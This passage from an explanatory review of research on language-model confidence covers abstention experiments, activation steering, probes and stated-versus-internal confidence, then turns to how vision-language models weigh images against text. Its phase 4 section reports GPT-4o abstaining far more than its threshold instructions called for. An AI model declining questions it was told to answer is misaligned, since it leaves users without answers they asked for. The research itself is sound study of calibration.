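| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 38% | −5.57 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 74% | −5.46 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 68% | −4.51 |

Gemma, an open model from Google, was the least accurate of the four and abstained the least. The fits suggest that it abstained less because it was less cautious, not because it trusted its knowledge more, since it tended to answer whenever its confidence was above about 38%. The abstention rates of DeepSeek and Qwen differ by 38 points, but their midpoints are only seven points apart, which would account for a gap of roughly ten. Most of the difference must come from DeepSeek's lower measured confidence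 on these questions, although it was slightly more accurate than Qwen. Abstention rates alone would not have shown whether caution or confidence caused these differences.

Kumaran and colleagues left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. So few abstentions make a fit imprecise, but leaving the model out means that their conclusion about "all models tested" covers only models that abstain fairly often. In a model that almost never abstains, confidence might have no influence on the choice to answer or abstain.

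The phase 2 prompt also complicates the results. Models were told that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and that it was better to be safe than sorry. A model could therefore choose the fifth option because it was quite sure that all four answers were wrong. The advice also raises the caution threshold, so the midpoints in the table are specific to these models and this prompt. A less cautious prompt would probably have lowered them.

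### Steering Gemma's confidence

A correlation between confidence and abstention does not show whether confidence affects the decision. In phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues tried to change Gemma's confidence directly by activation steering. They derived the steering direction from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, chosen by the gap between Gemma's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining. The gap was large for the high-confidence questions and small for the low-confidence ones.

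They then steered Gemma on 500 other questions. Without steering, it abstained on about 28%. It abstained on 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. These figures are averages over the model's middle layers, 30 to 40. Gemma answered nearly three times as many questions with the strongest push towards high confidence as with the strongest push towards low confidence, but its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. The additional answers were therefore right about half the time, well above the 25% that guessing would give.

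Steering could have reduced abstention by making Gemma surer of its answers or by making it less cautious. Kumaran and colleagues used mediation analysis to separate these two explanations. This method estimates how much an intervention changes an intermediate quantity and how strongly that quantity predicts the outcome when the intervention is held fixed. The product of the two estimates is the part of the intervention's effect that occurs through the intermediate quantity.

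The intermediate quantity for confidence was the change in Gemma's probability for its best answer minus the change in its probability for abstaining. The one for caution, or policy, was the change in how likely Gemma was to abstain at a given level of confidence. Steering had a total effect of −0.82 on the logistic scale, of which −0.55 (67.1%) came through confidence and −0.22 (26.2%) through policy. Allowing for question difficulty raised the confidence share slightly, to 71.0%.

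These percentages are not shares of a whole, because the three parts of the effect add up to −1.09, a third more than the total. The third part, −0.32, ran through neither path. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the curved logistic scale and say that the relative sizes are still meaningful.

### Whether steering changed confidence or caution

The steering experiment shows that a direction in Gemma's activations controls how often it abstains. It is less clear that this direction represents confidence.

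One reason is that the gap used to find the direction already includes the probability of abstaining. On the 25 large-gap questions, Gemma gave its best answer an average probability of 0.64 and abstention 0.12. On the small-gap questions, where it came close to abstaining, the averages were 0.29 and 0.27. The two sets therefore differ in how close Gemma came to abstaining as well as in how sure it was. A direction that represented only readiness to answer would also separate them, and adding it would reduce abstention without making Gemma any surer.

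Kumaran and colleagues used only questions that Gemma had answered correctly, so that the direction would not simply separate right answers from wrong ones, and they balanced the option numbers across the two sets. They took the activations from phase 2 because steering is normally done in the setting where the direction was found, and because phase 2 is the only phase in which confidence feeds into a decision about abstaining. Since Gemma was making that decision, the direction may also reflect its readiness to answer. A cleaner test would be to find the direction in phase 1, where Gemma could not abstain, and then apply it in phase 2.

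The mediation analysis has a related weakness. Gemma always gave the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when abstention had a higher probability than the best answer. The analysis measures "confidence" as the change in the difference between those two probabilities. Before steering, the best answer averaged 0.37 and abstention 0.25, a difference of 0.12. On a question with these values, steering that lowered the difference by 0.20 would put abstention ahead by 0.08, and Gemma would abstain. Because this difference directly determines whether Gemma abstains, it is nearly inevitable that most of the effect runs through it, even if steering changed only Gemma's caution.

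Another part of the same study supports this worry. When Kumaran and colleagues measured GPT-4o's confidence after giving it a threshold and the option to abstain, confidence had a correlation of −0.91 with abstention, and the threshold had almost no separate influence. They concluded that this later confidence already incorporated the decision, so they relied on phase 1 confidence elsewhere. The confidence in the mediation analysis also comes from a setting where Gemma could abstain.

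Accuracy doesn't distinguish the two explanations either, because a model that becomes surer of everything and a model that becomes less cautious will both answer more questions and get slightly more of them wrong. Steering is still good evidence that Gemma's abstention depends on an internal state that an experimenter can change and that is at least closely related to confidence. But it does not show that Gemma abstained less because it was surer.

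### Telling models how cautious to be

Phase 4 changed the model's caution without changing its confidence. The prompt instructed the model to judge silently, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely its answer was to be right. If this figure was above a threshold T, the model was to give the answer. Otherwise it was to choose option 5, which now meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. The model received all 1,000 questions at each threshold from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10. The prompt contained no false claim about missing answers, so it avoids the main ambiguity of phase 2.

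The threshold and phase 1 confidence affected GPT-4o's choices by about the same amount. Adding confidence to a fit that contained only the threshold raised its score from 0.11 to 0.24. This is better evidence than phase 2 gave that confidence matters for abstention, because the relationship held while the instructions about caution varied. Each 10-point increase in the threshold made the remaining answers only about 1.1 percentage points more reliable.

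The fit also shows how closely each model followed the instruction. For a given confidence C, in per cent, it yields the threshold at which the model is as likely to answer as to abstain:

T* = scale × C + shift.

A model that followed the instruction perfectly would have a scale of 1 and a shift of 0, so its T* would be 80% when it was 80% sure.

| Model | Scale | Shift | T* at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
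| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67% |

GPT-4o was more cautious than its instructions called for at every level of confidence. Even when it was 100% sure, its T* was only about 80%. At 60% confidence the formula gives a T* of 10%, so GPT-4o would be as likely to abstain as to answer when told to answer if it was more than 10% sure. DeepSeek seems to have followed the rule most closely, but the table leaves out question difficulty, which shifts DeepSeek's T* by about 32 points between the hardest and easiest questions.

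Kumaran and colleagues suggest that these departures reflect how the models implicitly weigh errors, with GPT-4o treating a mistake as worse than an unnecessary refusal. The data cannot rule out another explanation. The prompt asked each model to compare the threshold with its own silent estimate, which nobody observed, whereas the formula uses a probability that the researchers rescaled to match accuracy. If GPT-4o silently put its chances of being right at 46% whenever its rescaled confidence was 80%, it would produce the same T* by following the instruction exactly. It would then be less sure than the researchers' measure suggests, and no more cautious than it was told to be. An outside measure can separate a model's confidence from its caution only if it matches the confidence the model uses when deciding whether to answer.

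With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases and chose one that produced 100% abstention at the 100% threshold. They report that 13 of the 20 produced more than 80% abstention at that threshold, so the chosen prompt was not the only one to produce high abstention. Still, choosing it this way guarantees that Gemma will seem responsive to thresholds, so the results show what Gemma can do with suitable wording, not what it usually does. The choice has less effect on the evidence about the influence of confidence, because they did not select the prompt to produce that influence.

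### Models that ignore the stakes

Other experiments suggest that many models hardly respond to stated stakes. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models the penalty for a wrong answer and left them to work out how confident they needed to be to answer. They tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with penalties of up to 100 points. The models abstained almost as rarely at the highest penalties as at the lowest, and their stated confidence also stayed flat.

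The models stated less confidence than their answers implied. At a penalty of 100, an observer who assumed that they cared about the points would infer that they were at least 99% sure of nearly every answer they gave. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 51%. With penalties of 10 or more, it should have answered only when it was more than 91% sure, and its choices matched what its stated confidence required just 19% of the time. Wang and colleagues then applied the formula to the model's stated confidence and let the result decide whether it answered. GPT-5-nano's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost zero. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding had hardly any effect.

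Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's real confidence might fit its choices better than its stated confidence does. But that would explain the results only if the models were almost certain of nearly all their answers to questions they often got wrong. More likely, the penalties had little influence on their choices.

Abstention can also rise for reasons unrelated to confidence or stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions. A right answer scored 1 point, a wrong one 0, and an abstention t points, so answering had the higher expected score only when confidence was above t. With t at 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage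 points. Someone who saw only the 91% result at 0.75 could have taken it as a sign of widespread doubt, when it was mostly a response to the added line.

Moon also used a check that requires no measure of confidence. If a model follows the rule and its confidence in an answer stays the same, it cannot decline a question at a low threshold and then answer it at a higher one. Without the added line, some versions broke this condition on up to 40% of the questions. In another test, Moon told the models how likely a candidate answer was to be right, for example 60%, and asked them whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. They barely used an estimate of their accuracy even when they were given one, so lacking a good estimate was not their only problem.

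Moon's models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than most models in the four-phase experiment, and size may account for some of the difference. Moon also cites a case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models did abstain more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four would have scored higher by abstaining every time. Some models respond to the stakes under some prompts, so an experimenter who wants to infer confidence from a model's choices first has to vary the stakes and show that the model responds.

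### Stated confidence as a second predictor

The four-phase experiment measures confidence using the same probabilities that determine the model's answers. Abstention might then depend only on how much more probable one option is than the others, without the model evaluating its answer. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model after phase 1 to state its confidence on their scale of ten verbal grades.

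These grades predicted correctness poorly, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60 across the four models, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for answer-probability confidence. The two measures correlated only moderately (0.32 to 0.43). The grades still helped predict abstention in all four models, in both phase 2 and phase 4, after controlling for answer probabilities, difficulty and the other features of the questions. For GPT-4o in phase 2, adding the grades raised the fit score from 0.153 to 0.215. For Gemma, the grades predicted abstention better than answer probabilities did. The effect was weakest in DeepSeek, where the grades raised the score by only 0.002 in phase 4.

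This result links what models say to what they do. The grades cannot be after-the-fact justifications for abstaining, because the models gave them in separate requests that offered no option to abstain. The result also means that answer probabilities alone do not capture everything that guides abstention. Kumaran and colleagues think the grades may come from a partly separate process in which the model evaluates its own answer, though they note that their results do not establish this.

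Even after Kumaran and colleagues controlled for both measures of confidence, Gemma's activations just before it answered in phase 1 predicted its phase 2 abstentions with an AUROC of 0.77. The additional information could be a form of confidence that neither measure captures, or a tendency to decline certain kinds of question, which would be a matter of caution. Kumaran and colleagues leave open what it is. They found no sign that Gemma used hidden knowledge of whether it was right. The information about correctness that a probe could read from the activations, beyond what the two measures captured, predicted abstention no better than chance. But the probe was weak, with an AUROC of 0.59 for correctness, so it could have missed such knowledge.

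A model's stated confidence is only weakly related to its accuracy, but it predicts whether the model will answer or abstain better than that weak relation would suggest. In later work, Kumaran argues that stated confidence reflects how committed a model is to an answer more than whether the answer is correct.

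## What a model's stated confidence tracks

People who ask a model how sure it is usually want to know how likely its answer is to be right. In the four-phase experiment, stated confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right, but Kumaran and colleagues found that it helped predict which questions a model would decline. Kumaran later tested whether stated confidence better predicts what a model will do with an answer than whether the answer is correct.

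### Rating an answer before deciding whether to give it

In this experiment, a model first answers a question. The second request includes the question and the model's answer, and the model rates how likely the answer is to be right, either on a scale of ten verbal grades or as a number from 0 to 100. The third request introduces a choice that the first two did not mention. The model can commit to the answer, which then goes to an imaginary user, or abstain, in which case the user gets "I don't know".

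The design follows experiments in which rodents choose left or right by smell and then either wait for a delayed reward or give up and start a new trial. Giving up is the measure of low confidence in those experiments. A model can also state its confidence, so Kumaran could compare the statement with the decision. Unlike in the four-phase experiment, abstaining doesn't compete with the answer options, because the answer is already fixed. The third request also leaves out the rating, so a model cannot simply match its decision to a number it has just read.

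One group of four models answered without reasoning first: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. A second group of four reasoned at length before answering: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 again, with its reasoning switched on. The first group answered multiple-choice questions from SimpleQA and from MMLU-Pro, a set of science and engineering questions with ten options each. The second group answered the same questions, plus hard ones from SuperGPQA, which covers graduate-level subjects, and free-text ones from Humanity's Last Exam.

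### The decision-truth gap

Kumaran computes two AUROCs for each measure of confidence on the same answers and calls the difference between them the decision-truth gap:

gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness.

A positive gap means the measure is better at separating answers the model will keep from answers it will withhold than at separating right answers from wrong ones. For example, Gemma 4's verbal grades on SimpleQA had an AUROC of 0.80 for abstention and 0.53 for correctness, a gap of about +0.26.

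That was the largest gap for verbal grades among the models that did not reason first, under the standard request to commit or abstain. The smallest was +0.05 and the median +0.13. The gaps for answer-probability confidence ranged from −0.06 to +0.14, with a median of +0.02, but were clearly positive for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o on SimpleQA. Numerical ratings mostly had large gaps too, but they failed completely for Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where it gave nearly every answer 100.

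The standard request, like phase 2 of the four-phase experiment, included the advice that it was better to be safe than sorry. Kumaran repeated the experiment without this advice. GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but the gap for its verbal grades rose from +0.12 to +0.18. Gemma 4's gap rose from +0.26 to +0.41. Removing the advice greatly changed how often some models abstained, but the gap for verbal grades was still positive in every case.

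Among the reasoning models, the gap was positive in 15 of the 16 model-benchmark pairs, with a median of +0.16. The exception was Kimi K2 Think on Humanity's Last Exam, at −0.08. Gemini 3 Flash's gaps on SimpleQA (about +0.04) and MMLU-Pro (about +0.05) were too small to distinguish from zero with the number of questions it answered.

### Why an accurate signal can have a gap

Even a perfectly calibrated signal can have a positive gap, so a gap doesn't by itself show that stated confidence tracks something other than truth. Suppose a model gives 40 answers and abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.6.

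| Stated confidence | Right | Wrong | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 | Commit |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | Commit |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | Abstain |
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | Abstain |

Every answer the model gives has higher confidence than every answer it withholds, so the AUROC for abstention is 1. For correctness, there are 24 × 16 = 384 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has higher confidence in 254 pairs and the same confidence in 76. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (254 + 38) / 384, or 0.76. The abstention AUROC is 0.24 higher, a larger gap than most of those Kumaran found, even though this model's confidence is an honest and accurate estimate of correctness.

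The gap between the two AUROCs comes from the sharp cut-off. At a confidence of 0.7, the model's decision is fixed, but its answer still has a 30% chance of being wrong. If the model instead committed to nine of the ten answers at 0.9, seven at 0.7, five at 0.5 and three at 0.3, its confidence would predict its decisions only as well as it predicts correctness. Both AUROCs would be 0.76, with no change in the model's confidence.

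The contrast with answer-probability confidence does not settle the matter either. If a model abstains when the confidence it would state is too low, the cut-off has its full effect on stated confidence. It has a weaker effect on any signal that is only correlated with stated confidence, and that signal may show no gap.

### Removing answer probabilities from stated confidence

Kumaran acknowledges this problem and describes two accounts of stated confidence. In the first, stated confidence is a noisy estimate of correctness, and the model abstains when the estimate is low. In the second, it also includes a component that affects the decision to abstain but is unrelated to correctness.

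To distinguish them, Kumaran removes the part of stated confidence that answer probabilities can account for. A straight line fitted to all of a model's answers predicts stated confidence from answer-probability confidence. If the line predicts 0.70 for an answer and the model states 0.85, the residual is +0.15. Kumaran then tests whether these residuals predict abstention, correctness or neither.

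Answer-probability confidence is a reasonable stand-in for evidence of correctness in the models that did not reason before answering. When Kumaran used it together with the verbal and numerical ratings to predict correctness, it alone accounted for 42% to 87% of the explained variation, and the two ratings each added little of their own.

This table gives the results for verbal grades. The last two columns are AUROCs for the residuals.

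| Model and benchmark | Gap, verbal grades | Gap, answer probability | Residual: abstention | Residual: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, SimpleQA | +0.23 | +0.14 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 4, SimpleQA | +0.26 | −0.04 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | +0.12 | +0.10 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 3, SimpleQA | +0.10 | −0.06 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3, MMLU-Pro | +0.12 | +0.02 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 4, MMLU-Pro | +0.18 | +0.02 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
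| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | +0.14 | +0.02 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3, MMLU-Pro | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

After the part they share with answer-probability confidence was removed, verbal grades still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). The abstention result varied. GPT-4o's grades on SimpleQA kept only 17% of their power to predict abstention, so most of the information they carried about its decisions was also in its answer probabilities. In the reverse test, answer-probability confidence without the part it shares with verbal grades still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

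Kumaran argues that, on the first account, the residuals are only measurement noise and so should not predict abstention. This holds only if the noise arises when the model states its confidence and does not affect its decision. Suppose a model overestimates its chances by 0.2 whenever a question is about football, and both its rating and its decision depend on the inflated estimate. The residuals would then predict abstention but not correctness, even though the model is stating the same estimate it acts on. The test shows that ratings and decisions share something that is absent from the answer probabilities and does not predict correctness. That could be a readiness to commit, but it could also be a mistaken belief about being right. Kumaran allows for something like this, noting that an estimate need not be accurate to count as confidence.

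Some of the residuals score below 0.5 for correctness, so higher residual confidence went with wrong answers. Kumaran takes this as further evidence against the first account. But the subtraction alone can produce such scores if the two measures share something unrelated to correctness, because removing the shared part then also removes too much of the information about correctness.

The test is much weaker for reasoning models. By the end of a long chain of reasoning, a model has usually settled on an answer, and its probabilities no longer reflect its earlier doubts. Kumaran could compute answer-probability confidence for only seven of the 16 combinations, and in four of these it predicted correctness less well than stated confidence did. Stated confidence kept a median of 87% of its power to predict abstention, but this means little because controlling for such a poor measure of the evidence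 may leave much of the evidence unaccounted for. The reasoning models also saw their reasoning again both when they rated the answer and when they decided what to do with it, so expressions of doubt in that text could have separately lowered the rating and encouraged abstention.

### What Gemma's activations predict

Kumaran also examined Gemma 4's activations at the position just after its answer, before the prompt mentioned committing or abstaining. One linear probe predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.66 at its best layer. Another predicted whether the model would later commit or abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94 at its best layer. All three measures of confidence combined predicted correctness about as well as the first probe, but predicted the decision with an AUROC of only about 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about the coming decision that the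 three measures did not capture.

Most of this information appeared only once there was an answer to evaluate. A probe at the end of the question predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.68. In Gemma 3, the probes after the answer gave almost the same results as in Gemma 4, at 0.64 for correctness and 0.95 for the decision.

A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The directions for correctness and the decision had a cosine similarity of −0.01, so Gemma 4 seems to represent the two separately. But this result is less striking given that most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, and that Gemma 4's decisions had little to do with correctness. On SimpleQA it withheld 14% of its right answers and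 17% of its wrong ones, so even a signal that matched its decisions perfectly would have had an AUROC of only 0.51 for correctness.

Steering provides causal evidence. Kumaran derived one direction from answers with high and low verbal grades and another from answers with high and low answer-probability confidence. In the relevant layers of Gemma 4, these two directions overlapped moderately, with cosine similarities of 0.35 to 0.48. To isolate what was specific to stated confidence, Kumaran subtracted the overlap:

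v′ = v − (v · p) p,

where v is the direction for verbal grades and p is the direction for answer probabilities, scaled to length 1. The result, v′, is at right angles to p. Pushing Gemma 4 towards low confidence along v′ while it decided raised its abstention rate. Pushing it the other way lowered the rate slightly, perhaps because Gemma 4 rarely abstained anyway. The part specific to answer probabilities also affected abstention, so the decision depends on both.

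This is good evidence that whatever distinguishes high grades from low ones in Gemma 4 also helps determine what the model does. It does not show that stating a grade causes the decision, and Kumaran does not claim this. The steering result also comes from only one model. In Gemma 3, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.80 where the decision was easiest to predict, and Kumaran did not try to separate them because too little would have remained to interpret. Stated confidence and answer probabilities may be less distinct in some models than in others.

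### How a model produces its rating

Kumaran is the study's only author, and much of the work it builds on comes from the same group at Google DeepMind. One of the group's papers, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), explains why the position after the answer matters. It tests, mainly in Gemma 3, whether a model works out its confidence when someone asks for it or evaluates its answer straight away and retrieves the result later.

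At each position in a text, Gemma can use only what has come so far, so at the line break after its answer, it cannot yet have processed the request for a rating that follows. Yet when the researchers replaced the activations at that line break with those from a question Gemma was unsure about, a confident rating fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Activations from another question Gemma was confident about had much less effect.

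The researchers also blocked the routes that could carry information to the position where Gemma produces its rating. With a short prompt, blocking the route from the line break changed up to 21% of ratings. Blocking the routes from the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. Gemma therefore seems to store an evaluation soon after answering and use it later. However, 21% is a modest share, and the researchers accept that other routes may contribute.

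The stored evaluation contains information beyond the answer's probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while activations at the line break explained 38%. This supports Kumaran's later claim that stated confidence reflects more than these probabilities, but it doesn't show whether the additional information concerns the answer's truth or the model's commitment to it.

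A model's confidence ratings seem to leave out much of what its activations reveal about its accuracy. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single direction in the activations tracked how often the model got a question right over 50 attempts, with a correlation of 0.80. The direction that tracked its stated confidence was almost at right angles to it. Steering along a confidence direction could raise or lower the ratings considerably. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's average rating on mathematics problems was 45% without steering and ranged from 18% to 86% with it.

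Miao and Ungar also found that the alignment between a model's directions for confidence and accuracy depends on the form of the request. The two were weakly aligned when the model only rated its chances of answering a question correctly, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated itself in the same reply, the similarity was negative, reaching −0.63. Kumaran collected ratings in a separate request, so this effect cannot explain the decision-truth gap.

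*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a more extreme failure. Small models trained to follow instructions gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right, while probes could predict correctness on the same questions with scores of 0.6 to 0.8. In Gemma 4, by contrast, a probe for correctness did no better than the model's three measures of confidence combined. Overconfident models therefore don't necessarily contain a much better estimate than the one they report.

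### Agreement with answer probabilities across 30 models

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with answer probabilities on a much larger scale. They tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The models rated their confidence in their answers from 0 to 10.

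Averages overstated how well stated confidence tracked answer probability on individual questions. The correlation was 0.48 when both measures were averaged over each combination of model, task and prompt, but the mean correlation across questions within a combination was only 0.135. Stated confidence can therefore be higher in settings where answer probabilities are higher without showing which particular answers are less probable. This limits its use in deciding when to abstain, because that decision is about a particular answer.

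Models trained to follow instructions had slightly higher correlations than models without that training (0.17 compared with 0.12), but the difference could have been due to chance. Their confidence ratings were clearly less well calibrated, with an average calibration error of 0.29 compared with 0.19. Adding criticism, praise or irrelevant text to the prompt raised stated confidence and weakened its relation to answer probabilities. Asking the models to base their ratings on those probabilities did not significantly improve the match.

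Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel" that transmits only some of a model's internal confidence. For example, if a model gives a rating of 9 whenever its answer probability is between 0.6 and 0.99, the differences within that range can't be recovered from the rating. Models whose ratings were more spread out tended to have higher correlations between ratings and answer probabilities, but their ratings were also further from those probabilities in size.

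Lost information can explain why the two measures agree so poorly, but not everything Kumaran found. If stated confidence were only a degraded copy of answer probabilities, with random errors that played no part in decisions, it would not predict abstention once those probabilities were accounted for. Kumaran found that it still did. For lost information to explain this too, stated confidence would have to be a degraded copy of some other internal state, such as the evaluation Gemma stores after its answer. Zhang and colleagues allow for this, since they do not treat answer probabilities as a model's true uncertainty. However, they did not measure abstention, so their results cannot show whether that state is more closely related to the model's decisions than answer probabilities are.

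### Whether caution could explain both

A general tendency to caution might lower a model's ratings and make it abstain. This could raise the AUROC only if the caution varied from question to question, because the AUROC compares answers by the same model. Training could easily produce such variation. For example, a model that has learned to hedge about living people might give low ratings and abstain on questions about them, regardless of how often it answers those questions correctly.

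A model's caution about certain subjects would produce a positive gap and residuals that predict abstention but not correctness. On SimpleQA, Kumaran also adjusted for question difficulty, which changed the results for verbal grades by less than two percentage points in the models that did not reason first. This adjustment does not rule out caution as the explanation, because a model can be cautious about a topic that is not difficult. Steering does not rule it out either, since answers with low and high grades may differ in how cautious the model is about their subjects.

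Other steering experiments also link confidence reports to behaviour. *The Value Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in the model Qwen3 that concerns whether its work is going well. The researchers gave Qwen3 400 unfinished solutions to competition mathematics problems and asked whether the answer would probably be correct. Steering in the positive direction made it say "yes" more often, but less often when they reversed the question, which rules out a simple bias towards agreement. Steering also affected backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses directions derived from stated confidence to steer both ratings and backtracking.

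These experiments suggest that a common state influences a model's reports and actions in several settings, but they don't establish whether that state is an estimate of success or a broader tendency to go ahead. An experimenter could investigate this by comparing questions with the same topic and apparent risk, and by giving the model new evidence about its accuracy on them. An estimate of success should change in response to that evidence, while a habit of caution about the topic might not.

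### Reports that match behaviour but not truth

Stated confidence is sometimes a fairly good guide to correctness. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 for correctness on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Its verbal grades scored only 0.56 on the multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, report 0.956 and 0.937 for two models on 100 TriviaQA questions, after correcting errors in the benchmark. Those figures are based on only nine wrong answers from one model and eight from the other. Rewording the request for a rating also moved 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8.

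Even on TriviaQA, stated confidence predicted more than whether an answer was correct. In the study of error detection, Gemma 3 later judged whether its own answers were right. It approved 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, stated confidence predicted Gemma's approval with an AUROC of 0.74, while the answers' token probabilities did no better than chance. Since all of these answers were wrong, the confidence ratings must have reflected something other than correctness, such as how plausible each answer seemed to Gemma.

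*Beyond Confidence* (2026), which covers 12 models and 38 tasks, finds that models' reports of the effort a task takes and their ability to do it predict correctness better than their stated confidence does. Stated confidence can still be useful even if its absolute values are inaccurate. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano answer each question 16 times and weighted the votes by its confidence ratings, its accuracy rose from 73% to 78%.

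Agreement between what a model says and what it does is not evidence that either is reliable. In Kumaran's experiment, GPT-oss-120B got only 7% of its answers right on Humanity's Last Exam. Its verbal confidence grades predicted, with an AUROC of 0.83, whether it would stand by an answer, so its words and decisions largely agreed. Yet it stood by more than half of its answers, and about 92% of those were wrong.

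## How much weight models give to what they see

If a vision-language model calls a blue sky grey because the caption does, it may trust its own sight too little. Or the photograph may have been so blurred that even a model that fully trusted its sight would have followed the caption. To distinguish these cases, researchers first measure how the model responds to the image and the text separately, then present them together. Telling doubt from caution when a model declines a question is a similar problem with a similar solution.

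### Setting an image against a passage

In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) give a model a question, an image that supports one answer and a passage that supports another. For example, when the question is what colour the sky is, the image shows a clear blue sky and the passage describes an overcast grey one. Neither answer counts as correct. They degrade each source in six steps, blurring the image by up to 32 pixels and replacing up to 100% of the passage's words with random ones. Combining these steps gives 36 versions of each item.

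Models shift towards the passage's answer when the image is blurred, and towards the image's answer when the passage is scrambled. They could do this either by relying only on whichever source makes them more confident or by combining the two. If a model usually sides with the text, the passages may be more informative than the images, or the model may give text too much weight.

Psychologists had to answer the same questions about the human senses. Ernst and Banks (2002), in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*, had people judge the height of a ridge that they could see and touch. People's judgements were close to a weighted average of the two estimates, with the more reliable sense counting for more. The best weight for sight is

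(1 / σₛ²) / (1 / σₛ² + 1 / σₜ²),

where σₛ and σₜ are the typical errors of sight and touch alone. If sight is typically off by 1 mm and touch by 2 mm, sight gets a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2. A ridge that looks 50 mm high and feels 55 mm high should then seem 51 mm high. If blur raises the error of sight to 2 mm, both weights become 0.5 and the estimate moves to 52.5 mm. The combined estimate can also be more reliable than either sense alone, as Ernst (2006) points out.

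### From Bayes' rule to a weight on sight

When a model chooses between two answers, it has no heights to average, so Barua and colleagues add up evidence instead. They express a model's preference in log-odds:

preference = log [P(text's answer) / P(image's answer)].

A preference of 0 means the model gives the two answers equal probability. At +4 it favours the text's answer by about 55 to 1, and at −2 it favours the image's answer by about 7 to 1.

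According to Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing some evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by a ratio, which compares how probable the evidence would be under each answer. In logarithms the multiplication becomes addition:

joint preference = log [P(passage and image, given the text's answer) / P(passage and image, given the image's answer)] + prior.

The prior is the model's preference when it gets only the question.

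The next step assumes that the model treats the passage and the image as independent once the answer is fixed. If the sky really is blue, for example, the look of the photograph gives no further clue to the wording of the passage. The long term then splits in two:

joint preference = text evidence + image evidence + prior.

Text evidence and image evidence can be measured separately. When the model is given the question and the passage but no image, its preference is the text evidence plus the prior, so subtracting the prior leaves the text evidence. Repeating this with the image instead of the passage gives the image evidence.

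Finally, a source may count for more or less in company than it does alone, so each gets a weight:

joint preference = text weight × text evidence + sight weight × image evidence + prior.

A model that combined its own evidence consistently would have both weights at 1. The evidence is measured separately for each image and passage, but the weights are the same for all items in a dataset.

Suppose the text evidence is +4, the image evidence is −2 and the prior is 0. With a text weight of 0.6 and a sight weight of 1.0, the joint preference is

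0.6 × 4 + 1.0 × (−2) + 0 = +0.4,

which is a 60% chance of following the text. The model follows the text more often than not although it gives sight the larger weight. If both weights were 1, the chance would be 88%. If the weights stayed at 0.6 and 1.0 but blur halved the image evidence, it would be 80%.

### Four models and their weights

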